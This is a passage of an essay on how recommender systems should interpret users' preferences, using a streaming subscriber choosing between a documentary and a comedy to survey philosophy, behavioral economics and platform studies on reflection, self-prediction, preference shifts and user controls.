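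On Thursday the subscriber wanted to watch both films, and her desire for the comedy became her will. If she wanted to act on her desire for the documentary instead, the outcome went against her second-order volition. A wanton, who doesn't care which of her desires she acts on, would have the same viewing record if she had the same two desires, but nothing would have gone wrong for her. Frankfurt's view therefore depends on a fact about the subscriber that her viewing record doesn't show.

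Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. One of his examples is a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket but sees nothing good in doing so. The comedy is a harder case, because the subscriber probably does value a relaxing evening. Watson's distinction supports treating the documentary as her real preference only if she thought it was the better use of the evening, given how tired she was.

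Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin built an economic model of a similar conflict in 1981. It treats each person as a *doer*, who lives only for the moment, and a *planner*, who cares about the person's whole life and tries to restrain the doer, for example by setting rules (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017).

The planner also values Thursday's enjoyment, so it will sometimes choose the comedy. In the earlier invented example, the documentary gave the subscriber 2 units on the evening and 6 afterwards, and the comedy gave 5 and 1. A planner who counts every unit equally picks the documentary, 8 to 6. If a terrible day at work raised the comedy's value that evening from 5 to 8, the planner would pick the comedy, 9 to 8. Because the planner counts both the evening and afterwards, while the doer counts only the evening, the planner has a better claim to authority than the reflective self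 in the two-selves model, whose authority Kleinberg and colleagues simply assumed.

If the viewer's real preference is the one she forms on reflection, a recommender should put the documentary at the top of the screen on Thursday. It should also give more weight to surveys that ask for a considered judgment, and perhaps let her choose Thursday's film on Sunday and hold her to it.

### Objections to reflection

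A second-order desire is still a desire, so we can ask why it should have more authority than the desires it is about. The subscriber might want to be a documentary watcher only because her colleagues are, and might wish she cared less about their opinion. That wish would be a third-order desire that counts against choosing the documentary, and it could be questioned too. Watson raised this problem against Frankfurt. T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt asks a similar question about higher-order desires in his later articles, and answers that a person has the will she wants when she identifies wholeheartedly with some of them and not others.

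This helps with people who are wholehearted, such as a recovering gambler who is sure he wants to stop. It helps less with someone who would mildly like to watch more documentaries, because she may not have a settled view for a recommender to discover. A platform could ask her twice, a month apart, to see whether her answer changes, but she might give the same answer both times only because she habitually gives respectable answers.

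The other objection is that it is easy to make a plan when someone else has to carry it out. The political economist Thomas Schelling, whom *"Eyes Open" Self Control* quotes, thought that a person can act like two selves, one that hopes for healthy lungs and a long life and another that loves tobacco. According to the Partisan Review (1984), these selves find it hard to make a deal because they exist one after the other and so can't negotiate.

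When the subscriber in the example plans on Sunday to watch the documentary on Thursday, she gives up 3 units of Thursday's enjoyment and none of Sunday's. We can measure how much the plan matters to her by how much of Sunday's enjoyment she would give up to make sure she follows it. She counts the future at half its value, so on Sunday she values the documentary at 4 and the comedy at 3, and she would give up at most 1 unit. If locking in the documentary took an hour of tedious setup that reduced her enjoyment on Sunday by 1.5 units, she wouldn't bother, although she would gain 2 units later.

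So the subscriber is present-biased on Sunday too, and her choice seems wise only because she doesn't have to give up anything that day. A defender of reflection can answer that this is an advantage, since judges should have no stake in the case. But a judge also needs the facts, and on Sunday she didn't know how tired she would be on Thursday.

### When neither film ranks above the other

Bernheim and Rangel discuss this disagreement using the example of someone who picks one option when choosing in advance and the other when the time comes. Some people, they write, would trust the advance choice because it is made away from the temptation. Others would trust the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overintellectualize it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the choices themselves can't show which view is right, and they propose a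 rule that leaves the question open.

Under their rule, *x* ranks above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Since a save commits the subscriber to nothing, suppose that Netflix had asked her on Sunday to pick Thursday's film and would have played it. Add a golf tournament that she never watches if there is anything else on:

| Options | Choosing on Sunday for Thursday | Choosing on Thursday |
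|---|---|---|
| Documentary, comedy | Documentary | Comedy |
| Documentary, golf | Documentary | Documentary |
| Comedy, golf | Comedy | Comedy |
| All of them | Documentary | Comedy |

Both films rank above the golf, because she never chooses golf when either film is available. Neither film ranks above the other, because she chose the comedy on Thursday and the documentary on Sunday, with both available each time. Each film is therefore an *individual welfare optimum*, meaning that no available option ranks above it.

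Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person's choices can guide a planner acting on her behalf only if the description of each option leaves out who chose it and when. A planner deciding whether to give her a red car or a green car can ask which she would pick, because the color is the same whoever chooses. If "the comedy on Thursday, chosen on Sunday" and "the comedy on Thursday, chosen on Thursday" count as different options, her choices no longer conflict, but the planner can offer only "the comedy, chosen by the planner", which she has never chosen or rejected. A recommender is in the planner's position every time it decides what to show.

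The rule never overrules a choice, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer options. But it often leaves options unranked, because it places one option below another only if the person never chooses it when the other is available. If the subscriber watches the golf once because her brother is visiting, the rule no longer ranks the golf below either film, unless Netflix treats the visit as part of the circumstances.

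With present bias, the rule ranks even fewer options. Suppose Netflix adds a new comedy that gives her 5 units on the evening and 1.5 afterwards, while the old one gives 5 and 1. The new comedy is at least as good at both times, but the rule doesn't rank it above the old one. On Sunday she could lock in the old comedy, or wait until Thursday and choose between the new comedy and a reality show that gives 5.8 units on the evening and nothing afterwards. She foresees that on Thursday she would pick the reality show, which would be worth 5.8 to her then, against 5.75 for the new comedy. Seen from Sunday, the reality show is worth 2.9 and the old comedy 3, so she locks in the old comedy to avoid the reality show, even though the new comedy was available.

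Bernheim and Rangel derive the general condition. With these numbers, a film ranks above the old comedy only if half its value on the evening plus a quarter of its later value exceeds 3. The new comedy scores 2.875 and would need more than 2 units of later benefit to rank above the old one. Bernheim and Rangel say that when the time periods are short, the rule may be useful only for short-term problems such as procrastination, not for retirement planning.

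To get a clearer answer, an analyst has to leave out some choices. The documentary ranks first if we ignore choices made on the evening, and the comedy does if we ignore choices made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want the analyst to state the reasons, and they suggest leaving out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". A platform could apply this test to its own design. If the comedy had started by autoplay while she was looking for the remote, there would be a good case for not counting it as a choice. It is much harder to justify excluding the choice she actually made on Thursday, when she compared the films and remembered her plan.

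A recommender that followed this rule would stop suggesting golf and would show her both films side by side, with no grounds for saying that either was better for her. Without any exclusions, though, the rule would also give no basis for criticizing a service that made its Thursday screens more and more tempting, because whatever she picked would count as an optimum.

### Does the planner deserve to win?

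People who do want to exclude Thursday usually say it was a mistake, and that the subscriber would have watched the documentary if she had been thinking clearly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach "preference purification". They argue that it assumes a rational agent with a full set of preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell, and that we could read those preferences if we removed the shell.

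To purify the subscriber's preferences, we would have to remove the effects of her tiredness, her mood, the thumbnails and the order in which Netflix listed the films. The preferences left over might not rank documentaries against comedies. Her liking for comedies after a long day may simply be her taste, and it doesn't look like an error that hides her true one.

Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that preference purification doesn't need the inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, we can criticize the subscriber for believing that she should watch the documentary while choosing not to, without claiming that an inner agent knows better. But coherence alone doesn't favor either film, because she could make her attitudes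 fit by watching the documentary or by deciding that she doesn't need to and deleting it from My List.

Most writing on self-control treats the impulsive self as the problem, but the economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* (1991) that people need to be freed from their own rules as well as constrained. According to a summary at stafforini.com, a self too attached to rules can damage a person's mental health and stifle her spontaneity, and markets and advertising sometimes help her escape it. Suppose the subscriber has filled My List with worthy films, feels guilty whenever she opens it and has stopped enjoying her evenings. A recommender that keeps showing her comedies might then help her.

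Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that acting against one's own judgment can be the more rational choice. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, where she says that following one's best judgment can sometimes be significantly irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially so. The post points out that this happens when the judgment itself is unreasonable. For example, the subscriber might think she should never relax until she has learned something that day. One night she is exhausted and has to drive early the next morning, so she watches the comedy and feels weak-willed. Her impulse was a response to her exhaustion and the early drive, which her principle doesn't take into account.

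Arpaly's argument shows only that such cases exist, and Cowen's shows only that the planner can do harm. Neither is a reason to trust impulses in general, since people also act foolishly against sensible judgments. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether a person's plan was reasonable, and a platform has little evidence about that beyond the plan itself.

### How it feels to watch

A different approach is to ask which film would have felt better, regardless of what the person planned or chose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from *experienced utility*, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. People can report experienced utility as it happens (*instant utility*) or look back on it later (*remembered utility*).

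People's memories of an experience are an unreliable guide to how it felt. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed painful. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain, because it left a better memory.

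Kahneman and colleagues propose calculating the total utility of an experience from how it felt at each moment. Suppose Netflix could measure the subscriber's mood on a scale where zero is neutral, and she felt 4 points above neutral throughout a 90-minute comedy and 2 points above neutral throughout a 90-minute documentary. The comedy would give 360 point-minutes and the documentary 180. To match the comedy, the documentary would have to produce another 180 point-minutes afterwards. An hour of conversation about it at 3 points above neutral would be enough. The comedy would have the higher total utility if she never thought about the documentary again, however much she admired it.

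Forecasts of experience are unreliable too. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explain that people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. The subscriber was thinking about the documentary when she saved it, so she may have overestimated how much watching it would add to her week. Kahneman and Sugden consider asking people to reconstruct their day afterwards and report how they felt, which a streaming service could do with a small sample of viewers.

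The main attraction of judging recommendations by viewers' experience is that it would make the recommender's question empirical, but experience leaves out things people care about. A documentary about a famine might be miserable to watch and give little pleasure afterwards, and many people would still say they were right to watch it. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being faces serious conceptual difficulties. A service that relied on such measures would also be claiming to know better than the viewer, who might reject both the comedy it recommended and the mood scores behind the recommendation.

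### Regretting the virtuous choice

*Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that people come to regret, in time, having resisted temptation, whereas most arguments for the planner assume that they regret giving in to it. The paper uses the word *hyperopia* (farsightedness) to mean excessive self-control. The figures below are from a working paper in which Keinan and Kivetz describe the experiments in detail.

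In one study, 63 airport travelers and park visitors recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly asked them for a case from the previous week or from at least five years earlier, and for one where they had chosen work or one where they had chosen pleasure. They then rated their current feelings from 1 to 7:

| | Last week | Five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
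| Regret about choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret about choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt about choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Feeling of missing out after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Keinan and Kivetz explain the pattern by proposing that guilt fades while the sense of missing out persists or grows. But their study had only about 16 people per group and didn't follow the same decisions over time. Someone who remembers choosing work five years ago probably remembers it because she missed something special, such as a friend's wedding, whereas a choice from last week could be an ordinary evening at the office.

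Another study avoided this problem by using a single decision. The researchers offered 122 students a choice between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment magazine. The students knew they might win the prize they chose, so their choices weren't hypothetical. Of those who first predicted which choice they would regret more ten years later, 68% picked the magazine, compared with 34% of those who predicted their regret one day later and 40% of those who weren't asked about regret. In later experiments, reported in *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz again found that anticipating long-term regret loosens people's self-control.

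Keinan and Kivetz accept that people regret indulgences that do severe harm, such as smoking or compulsive shopping. Their claim is about everyday dilemmas, such as working versus going to the movies, an example Kivetz gives in Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*. The subscriber's choice on Thursday was quite close to this, but both of her options were movies. Few people look back after ten years and wish they had watched a different film on a weeknight. Among students who had considered the ten-year view, 42% explained their answers by mentioning things like enjoying life and making memories. A forgettable comedy offers no more of these than a documentary does, and an evening out with friends offers more than either.

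The experiments still weaken the idea that reflection naturally favors the intention. Researchers asked train travelers whether they would regret choosing a fruit salad more than a chocolate cake. Of those asked how they would feel a day later, 27% expected to regret the salad more, compared with 78% of those asked about five years later. Both groups were reflecting, but most people in each favored opposite choices. When the question gave no time, the figure was 24%, so a survey that simply asks "Will you regret this?" will probably get the short-term answer. A platform would have to choose between the next-day view and the five-year view.

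### The same evidence, read differently

Each account of preference gives the subscriber's record a different meaning:

| What Netflix learns | Choice | Reflection | Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't played the documentary a year after saving it | She doesn't want it | She may need a reminder | A save commits her to nothing, so it doesn't count as a choice | Nothing about how she would feel watching it |
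| On Friday she says she wishes she had watched it | Talk, until she plays it | Strong evidence for the documentary | Not a choice, so it doesn't affect the ranking | Her regret is a cost, but her memory of the comedy may be wrong |
| She thinks ten years ahead and picks the comedy | She prefers the comedy | She endorses the comedy, at least from that distance | One more choice in the comedy's favor, which still doesn't cancel Sunday's | A forecast, which may be wrong |

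The same is true of the platforms' experiments. When Facebook demoted posts that users would call bad for the world, people opened the app less often. If choices reveal people's real preferences, users lost something they wanted. If reflection does, they may have been glad to skip some of the lost visits. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the drop in visits doesn't show that either feed was better for users, because people didn't choose between the feeds. If experience is the standard, Facebook needed to find out how people felt during the time they would otherwise have spent on the app.

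## Does predicting a person's choices mean knowing their preferences better than they do?

On Sunday the subscriber meant to watch the documentary on Thursday. Netflix predicted that she would watch the comedy, and she did. It is tempting to conclude that Netflix knows what she likes better than she does. The argument for that conclusion goes:

1. A recommender predicts a person's choices more accurately than she does.
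2. Her choices show what she prefers.
3. So the recommender knows her preferences better than she does.

If predicting people's choices means knowing their preferences better than they do, a platform has little reason to ask them what they want. There is good evidence that people mispredict their own behavior, but much less that recommenders predict it better than they do. The claim that choices show preferences has more serious problems.

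### How badly people predict their own behavior

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At the two larger clubs, members could pay a flat monthly fee of $70 or more, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Those who paid the full monthly fee came about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Eight in ten would have paid less with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

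Some members may have chosen the flat fee knowingly, because a visit is easier to make when it costs nothing extra. That could explain the $17, but not why members kept paying for more than two full months, on average, after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence. Members expected to go more often than they did and to cancel promptly if they stopped.

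DellaVigna and Malmendier's direct evidence on expectations is weaker. Health club users forecast 9.5 visits for the following month, while the members in the records averaged 4.17. But the forecasts came from a survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and nobody recorded how often those people went. They reply that attendance varied little between groups. When they divided the members by age, gender and club, 23 of the 24 groups averaged fewer than 4.75 visits. Researchers who later recorded both the plans and the visits of the same new gym members found a similar shortfall.

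The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students what they would do in situations with a moral side, and what other students would do. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results of several of these experiments, and Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) gives those of another, in which students could donate part of their $5 fee:

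| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donating from a $5 fee | about half | $1.80 | $1.53 |

The students predicted other people fairly well and themselves badly. Some of the samples were small. The donations totaled $19.89 and averaged $1.53, so only 13 students faced the real choice. But the pattern is the same in all four rows.

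Dunning's explanation is that people allow for circumstances when they predict others and rely on their own intentions when they predict themselves. In another experiment, students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that being in a group would make other people 22 points less likely to help. When the researchers staged the spill, being in a group made people 27 points less likely to help. In the same way, the subscriber might know that most people don't watch documentaries after a hard day at work and still expect that she will.

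All these cases involve doing something admirable. According to *On the psychology of self-prediction*, people overestimate how likely they are to do things they find desirable or intend to do. So we should expect her to overestimate how many documentaries she will watch. The same research gives little reason to think she would be wrong about the comedy.

People can also overestimate how often they will do something and still have some idea of whether they will do it. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for predictions by another student who knew five facts about the person's view of the election. Dunning rightly presents this as a surprising success for the other student, but the two did about equally well. A platform can also correct for an error that always goes in the same direction.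 Since 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil and 43% did, at most 52% of those who said yes bought one. A platform that knew this would treat a yes as roughly an even chance that the person will buy. Meta's predictions of who would return likewise improved when it added people's own answers.

### Beating a friend and beating the person

The experiments in the table involved no algorithm. The best-known comparison between people and a recommender is *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The study used jokes because a friend seems likely to understand someone's sense of humor better than a computer would.

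In a column in Valley News (2016), Cass Sunstein described an experiment that compared a recommender's predictions with those of people's companions. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of people who had come to a Chicago museum together, mostly friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also predicted eight ratings from four, but it could use ratings from 454 people to learn which jokes the same people tend to like. Its predictions were more accurate than the partners'.

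*It's No Joke*, which quotes an article in Forbes, gives figures for 75 pairs of people, 71% of whom had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, a modest improvement on the humans' 57%. If the task was to pick the funnier of two jokes, guessing would score 50%, so neither did very well.

Yeomans and colleagues compared the recommender with friends and spouses, not with the person whose taste it was predicting. With jokes, that second comparison would hardly make sense, because someone can't say how funny she will find a joke without reading it, and once she has read it she is no longer predicting. The experiments show that, surprisingly, data on many strangers can predict a person's taste better than someone who has known her for years. They don't show that the recommender can predict her taste better than she can,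 which is the premise the argument requires.

People form opinions of films before seeing them, so researchers can compare their predictions with a recommender system's. Members of MovieLens, a recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, rate films they have seen elsewhere, and the site predicts their ratings of others. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage asked members whether they had seen particular films. If they hadn't, it asked what rating they expected to give and how sure they were. Some later watched the film and rated it, so researchers can compare that rating with both the member's guess and MovieLens's prediction. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) concludes that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

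This is the most direct test of the premise, and the premise fails it, at least for ratings. But the comparison could be biased in either direction. Members who guessed four stars may remember the guess and rate the film four stars to be consistent, which would favor the member. MovieLens also displays its predictions next to films, which would favor the system if members adjust their ratings toward the number they see. The comparison also leaves out films that people avoided because they expected to dislike them. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), which makes the guesses public, also records each time a member saw the question and ignored it, so researchers can check whether the members who answered were unusual.

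A recommender with Netflix's viewing data might do better than MovieLens, but it would still have trouble with some people. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites an experiment by Konstan and others (2008) in which even complete strangers could predict better than an automated recommender for users with unusual tastes. A system that learns from similar people has less to learn from about a user who resembles few others.

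A recommender that predicts a person's choices more accurately than she does may still be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree. Suppose a subscriber watches either a comedy or a documentary on each of 100 evenings. Netflix predicts 80 of her choices correctly, and she predicts 70. They make the same prediction on 60 evenings and are right on 55 of those. On the other 40 evenings, Netflix is right 25 times and she is right 15 times. Netflix is the better forecaster overall, but its predictions missed something she knew on those 15 evenings.

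### What she will do, enjoy and endorse

The MovieLens and gym results are compatible because gym members forecast what they would *do*, while MovieLens members forecast how much they would *like* a film if they watched it. A recommender could also try to predict what someone will *endorse* on reflection. The subscriber may play the comedy, enjoy it more than she would have enjoyed the documentary, and still think on Friday that the documentary would have been the better choice. Someone could forecast one of these three correctly and get the other two wrong.

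The claim that choices show preferences treats what people do, what they enjoy and what they endorse as the same thing. Platforms have the most data about what people do, so we would expect their predictions to be strongest there. They have to infer enjoyment and endorsement, which are states of mind. This is the inversion problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. Dunning says other people may predict someone's public actions as well as she can, but he makes an exception to his own thesis for her private doubts, anxieties and reservations, where he says she has privileged insight.

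Another reason not to score the subscriber's plan as a failed prediction is that a plan, like a shopping list, isn't wrong just because someone doesn't follow it. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. If the wife's list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not fix it.

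Netflix's prediction is like the detective's record, since it is wrong if it doesn't match what she watches. Her plan is more like the shopping list. When she watched the comedy instead, she either failed to carry out the plan or changed her mind for a good reason, but the plan had not been a false statement about Thursday. So saying that Netflix was right and she was wrong treats a prediction and a plan as the same kind of thing. A recommender that concludes from Thursday that she never really wanted the documentary is like a shopper who buys margarine by mistake and then changes "butter" to "margarine" on the list.

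People who make plans usually expect to carry them out, and that expectation can be wrong. The gym members expected to go more often than they did, and it cost them hundreds of dollars. But their bad forecast doesn't show that they were wrong about wanting to exercise. If someone had told them that they would go four times a month, not nine, many would have bought the ten-visit pass, and some would have looked for a way to go more often. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

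Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) helps explain why the forecast can't replace the plan. A person can treat "What will I do?" as a question about evidence, as an observer would, or as a question to settle by making up her mind. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. His history may give him good reason to expect to gamble again. But if he only forecasts what he will do, he is no longer deciding whether to gamble. A sensible gambler needs both points of view. He decides to stop, and because he knows his record, he also stays away from the casino.

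The subscriber can decide to watch a documentary on Thursday, but she can't decide to enjoy it. She can only predict that she will, and she may be wrong. If a recommender predicted her enjoyment better than she did, it would have information about her that she lacked. The MovieLens result suggests that people predict their enjoyment of films fairly well, but it doesn't rule out that a better system could predict it more accurately, or that people are worse at predicting their enjoyment of other things, such as an hour of short videos.

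Endorsement is partly a judgment and partly a forecast. A viewer can decide now whether a documentary is worth an evening by thinking about what is good in it, and a prediction can't replace that thinking. To say what she will think in a month, she partly has to forecast, and she may do that badly.

### Choices from a screen that the system filled

Choices are flawed evidence even of what someone wants now if the recommender decides what she can choose from. Suppose a viewer has no preference between comedies and documentaries and picks at random from the ten films on her screen. A system that always predicts "comedy" will be right 90% of the time if nine of the films are comedies, but only half the time if five are. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from which films she was shown.

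What the system shows may also change her tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models a user who repeatedly picks an item from a list the system shows her. After each choice, her state of mind, including her preferences, changes in a way that depends on the list. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move people toward those preferences. Usual measures of engagement would not reveal this, because a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would appear to perform well if she stayed engaged.

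To detect such shifts, Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences a user develops under a recommender with the ones she would have developed under a "safe" baseline. One of their baselines is a recommender that picks items at random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. They then ask how much less she would value the items she chose if she had the baseline preferences. For one item, the difference is

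*x* · *u*(recommender) − *x* · *u*(baseline)

where *x* describes the item, *u* describes her preferences, and the product is the item's value to her. In an invented example, a year of recommendations has raised the value she gets from a comedy to 0.9, while with random recommendations it would have been 0.5. Each comedy she picks adds 0.4 to the measure, and ten of them add 4. A large total is a reason to investigate the recommender.

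In a test of the idea on simulated users, a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove users' preferences to one spot, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. By the study's measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences.

The simulation shows that the shift can happen if people change in the way the model assumes. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause harmful shifts in practice. The strongest real-world evidence for such an effect is the shift in political views among X users switched to a ranked feed, though political views are only one kind of preference. A shift in taste is also not always bad. Someone who discovers Iranian cinema through Netflix's recommendations may be grateful for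 the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalize some harmless changes.

The possibility that recommendations change people's tastes weakens the argument that the system knows those tastes better than they do. If a year of recommended comedies made a subscriber fonder of comedies, Netflix may accurately predict that she will pick one, but that isn't evidence that it understood her tastes before the year began.

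### Does prediction only learn impulses?

A model learns to predict whatever its designers train it on, so critics of recommenders go too far when they say that predicting behavior can only serve people's impulses.

If a platform trains its recommender on clicks or minutes watched, the criticism is mostly right, because a click is easier to predict when the item is hard to resist. The criticism is weaker if the platform trains on retention, because opening an app the next day is a separate decision, though habit can also bring people back.

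A model could also learn from people's considered answers. Suppose Netflix asked a sample of subscribers every Sunday which of the past week's films they were glad to have watched, and trained a model on the replies. Its inputs could still be clicks and viewing times, as in Meta's survey model for Reels, but it would learn which patterns go with being glad later. If people are usually glad to have watched documentaries they nearly skipped, the model would rank them higher. It would predict how people feel after watching, and nothing in the method would favor impulses.

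Such a model might be inaccurate, as predictions of individual survey answers often are. Even if it were accurate, that would not show that the system knows people's preferences better than they do, because it would be trained on their own judgments and evaluated on how well it predicted them. At best, it would predict on Thursday what the subscriber will think on Sunday. That would be useful to her on Thursday, but it gives the platform no grounds for overruling what she says on Sunday.

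### A test of whether the system knows better

A streaming service could test the claim by comparing its picks with a subscriber's own. Each week, she would look through twelve films and choose the one she expected to be most glad she had watched. The recommender would choose from the same twelve. When the two choices differed, a coin toss would decide which film she got. The next day and again a month later, she would say whether she was glad she had watched it.

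She would have to answer without knowing who picked the film. Yeomans and colleagues found that people are averse to relying on recommender systems even when they are more accurate, so she might mark a film down if she knew an algorithm chose it. Hiding the source is difficult because she may remember her own picks. The service could ask her to pick several months' worth of films in one sitting, then leave out any she remembered choosing.

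If people endorsed the recommender's picks more often than their own, that would be evidence that it knew their preferences better than they did when they chose. High viewing figures for its picks wouldn't be evidence of this, since people might watch whatever the service put in front of them. The service would also have to allow for changes in taste, because the recommender's picks could be endorsed more often if it had spent a year making people fonder of those films. To do this, the service could include some people whose past recommendations had been random, much like the baseline that Carroll and colleagues use.

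A service might be able to show that its recommender picks better than its subscribers do on average long before it could show this for any one of them. Suppose people were glad about 70% of the recommender's picks and 60% of their own. With 200 evenings of each, the gap would be about twice its standard error, just enough to be fairly confident that it is real. Those 400 evenings could come from many subscribers, but a single subscriber would need more than a year to supply them, even if her choice differed from the recommender's every night.

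The test also uses the subscriber's later judgment as the standard. The recommender could beat her choice on Sunday only if she agreed with the recommender when she looked back a month later. Someone who claims that the system knows better than she does even after she has watched the film and thought it over would need another standard, such as a measure of how she felt while watching, and a reason to give it more weight than her own opinion.

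## What happens when users can tell the system what they want?

A recommender has less to predict when people tell it what they want, and most large platforms already let them. Meta's *User Control*, a page updated in March 2026, lists about twenty controls for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons, a list of words to hide, a chronological feed and a setting for political content.

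Few people use the controls that let them adjust their recommendations. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. On Facebook in the same year, people used negative reactions about once for every 200 positive ones.

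Some people who never use a control are content with their feeds, while others don't know the control exists or doubt that it does anything. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings, and some told the company that trying was "overwhelming". One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with measures like prompting people and placing the control beside each item, so low use depends partly on design.

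Rare signals can still be useful because, as with surveys, a model can use a few people's feedback to change the feed for everyone. In 2022 Facebook fed "lightweight" negative feedback, such as tapping the X that hides a post, into a model that predicts what people will dislike. More users then said posts were worth their time (up 3.3%), and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Hidden like counts

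In Meta's data, the use of a control depended heavily on its default setting. In a project called Daisy, the company tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal document that became public in a lawsuit by Massachusetts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% chose to hide like counts, while 35% left them hidden when the feature was on by default.

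Neither figure measures how many people prefer hidden counts. The 0.72% leaves out anyone who would have liked the feature but never found it. The 35% includes people who never noticed that the counts were missing, or didn't care enough to look for the setting.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the two figures together imply that about 1% of people wanted the counts hidden strongly enough to change the setting, 65% wanted them visible strongly enough to change it, and the other 34% would keep whichever default Meta gave them. The share who prefer hidden counts could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 35%, and the default determines what that 34% will see.

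Even the 65% may overstate the demand for visible like counts. Some people might restore the counts in the first week because the app looks wrong without them, even if they would have stopped missing them by the fourth. Users also can't express every preference through the setting. A teenager who is tired of competing for likes may want the counts hidden from everyone at her school, and hiding them on her own screen does little to achieve that. Still, the polling company CivicScience found that most users didn't plan to turn on either of the two options Meta announced, which fits the idea that most people like seeing the counts.

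Instagram launched the feature in May 2021 with hiding off by default, and Facebook dropped the project, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). The discussion paper says that teenagers responded similarly on both platforms, and that hiding counts improved their well-being but made popular posts harder to spot. The evidence on well-being is mixed, since an Instagram study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found 2% less negative social comparison but no effect on general well-being. At Meta's opt-in rate, any benefit would reach fewer than one user in a hundred.

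### Limits people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested a control that people set in advance and were then held to. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting and used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

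A randomly chosen group could also use Phone Dashboard to set a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so participants could not escape that day's limit by editing it. When a participant reached her limit, the app closed. Depending on the version she had been given, she could then get more time immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Setting limits was optional, but a survey asked participants what limits they would like and encouraged them to enter those.

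Before the experiment, 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34% said they weren't interested at all. Yet 89% of the group set limits that would have cut into their usual use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the final survey. The guided set-up probably explains much of the difference. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that most major platforms and devices already offer limits, but people rarely use them, partly because the settings are hard to find.

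Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why they kept the limits for weeks. Nor does it easily explain why 58% gave up money to keep the feature when the researchers offered payments to switch it off for three weeks. On average, participants valued keeping it for that period at $4.20.

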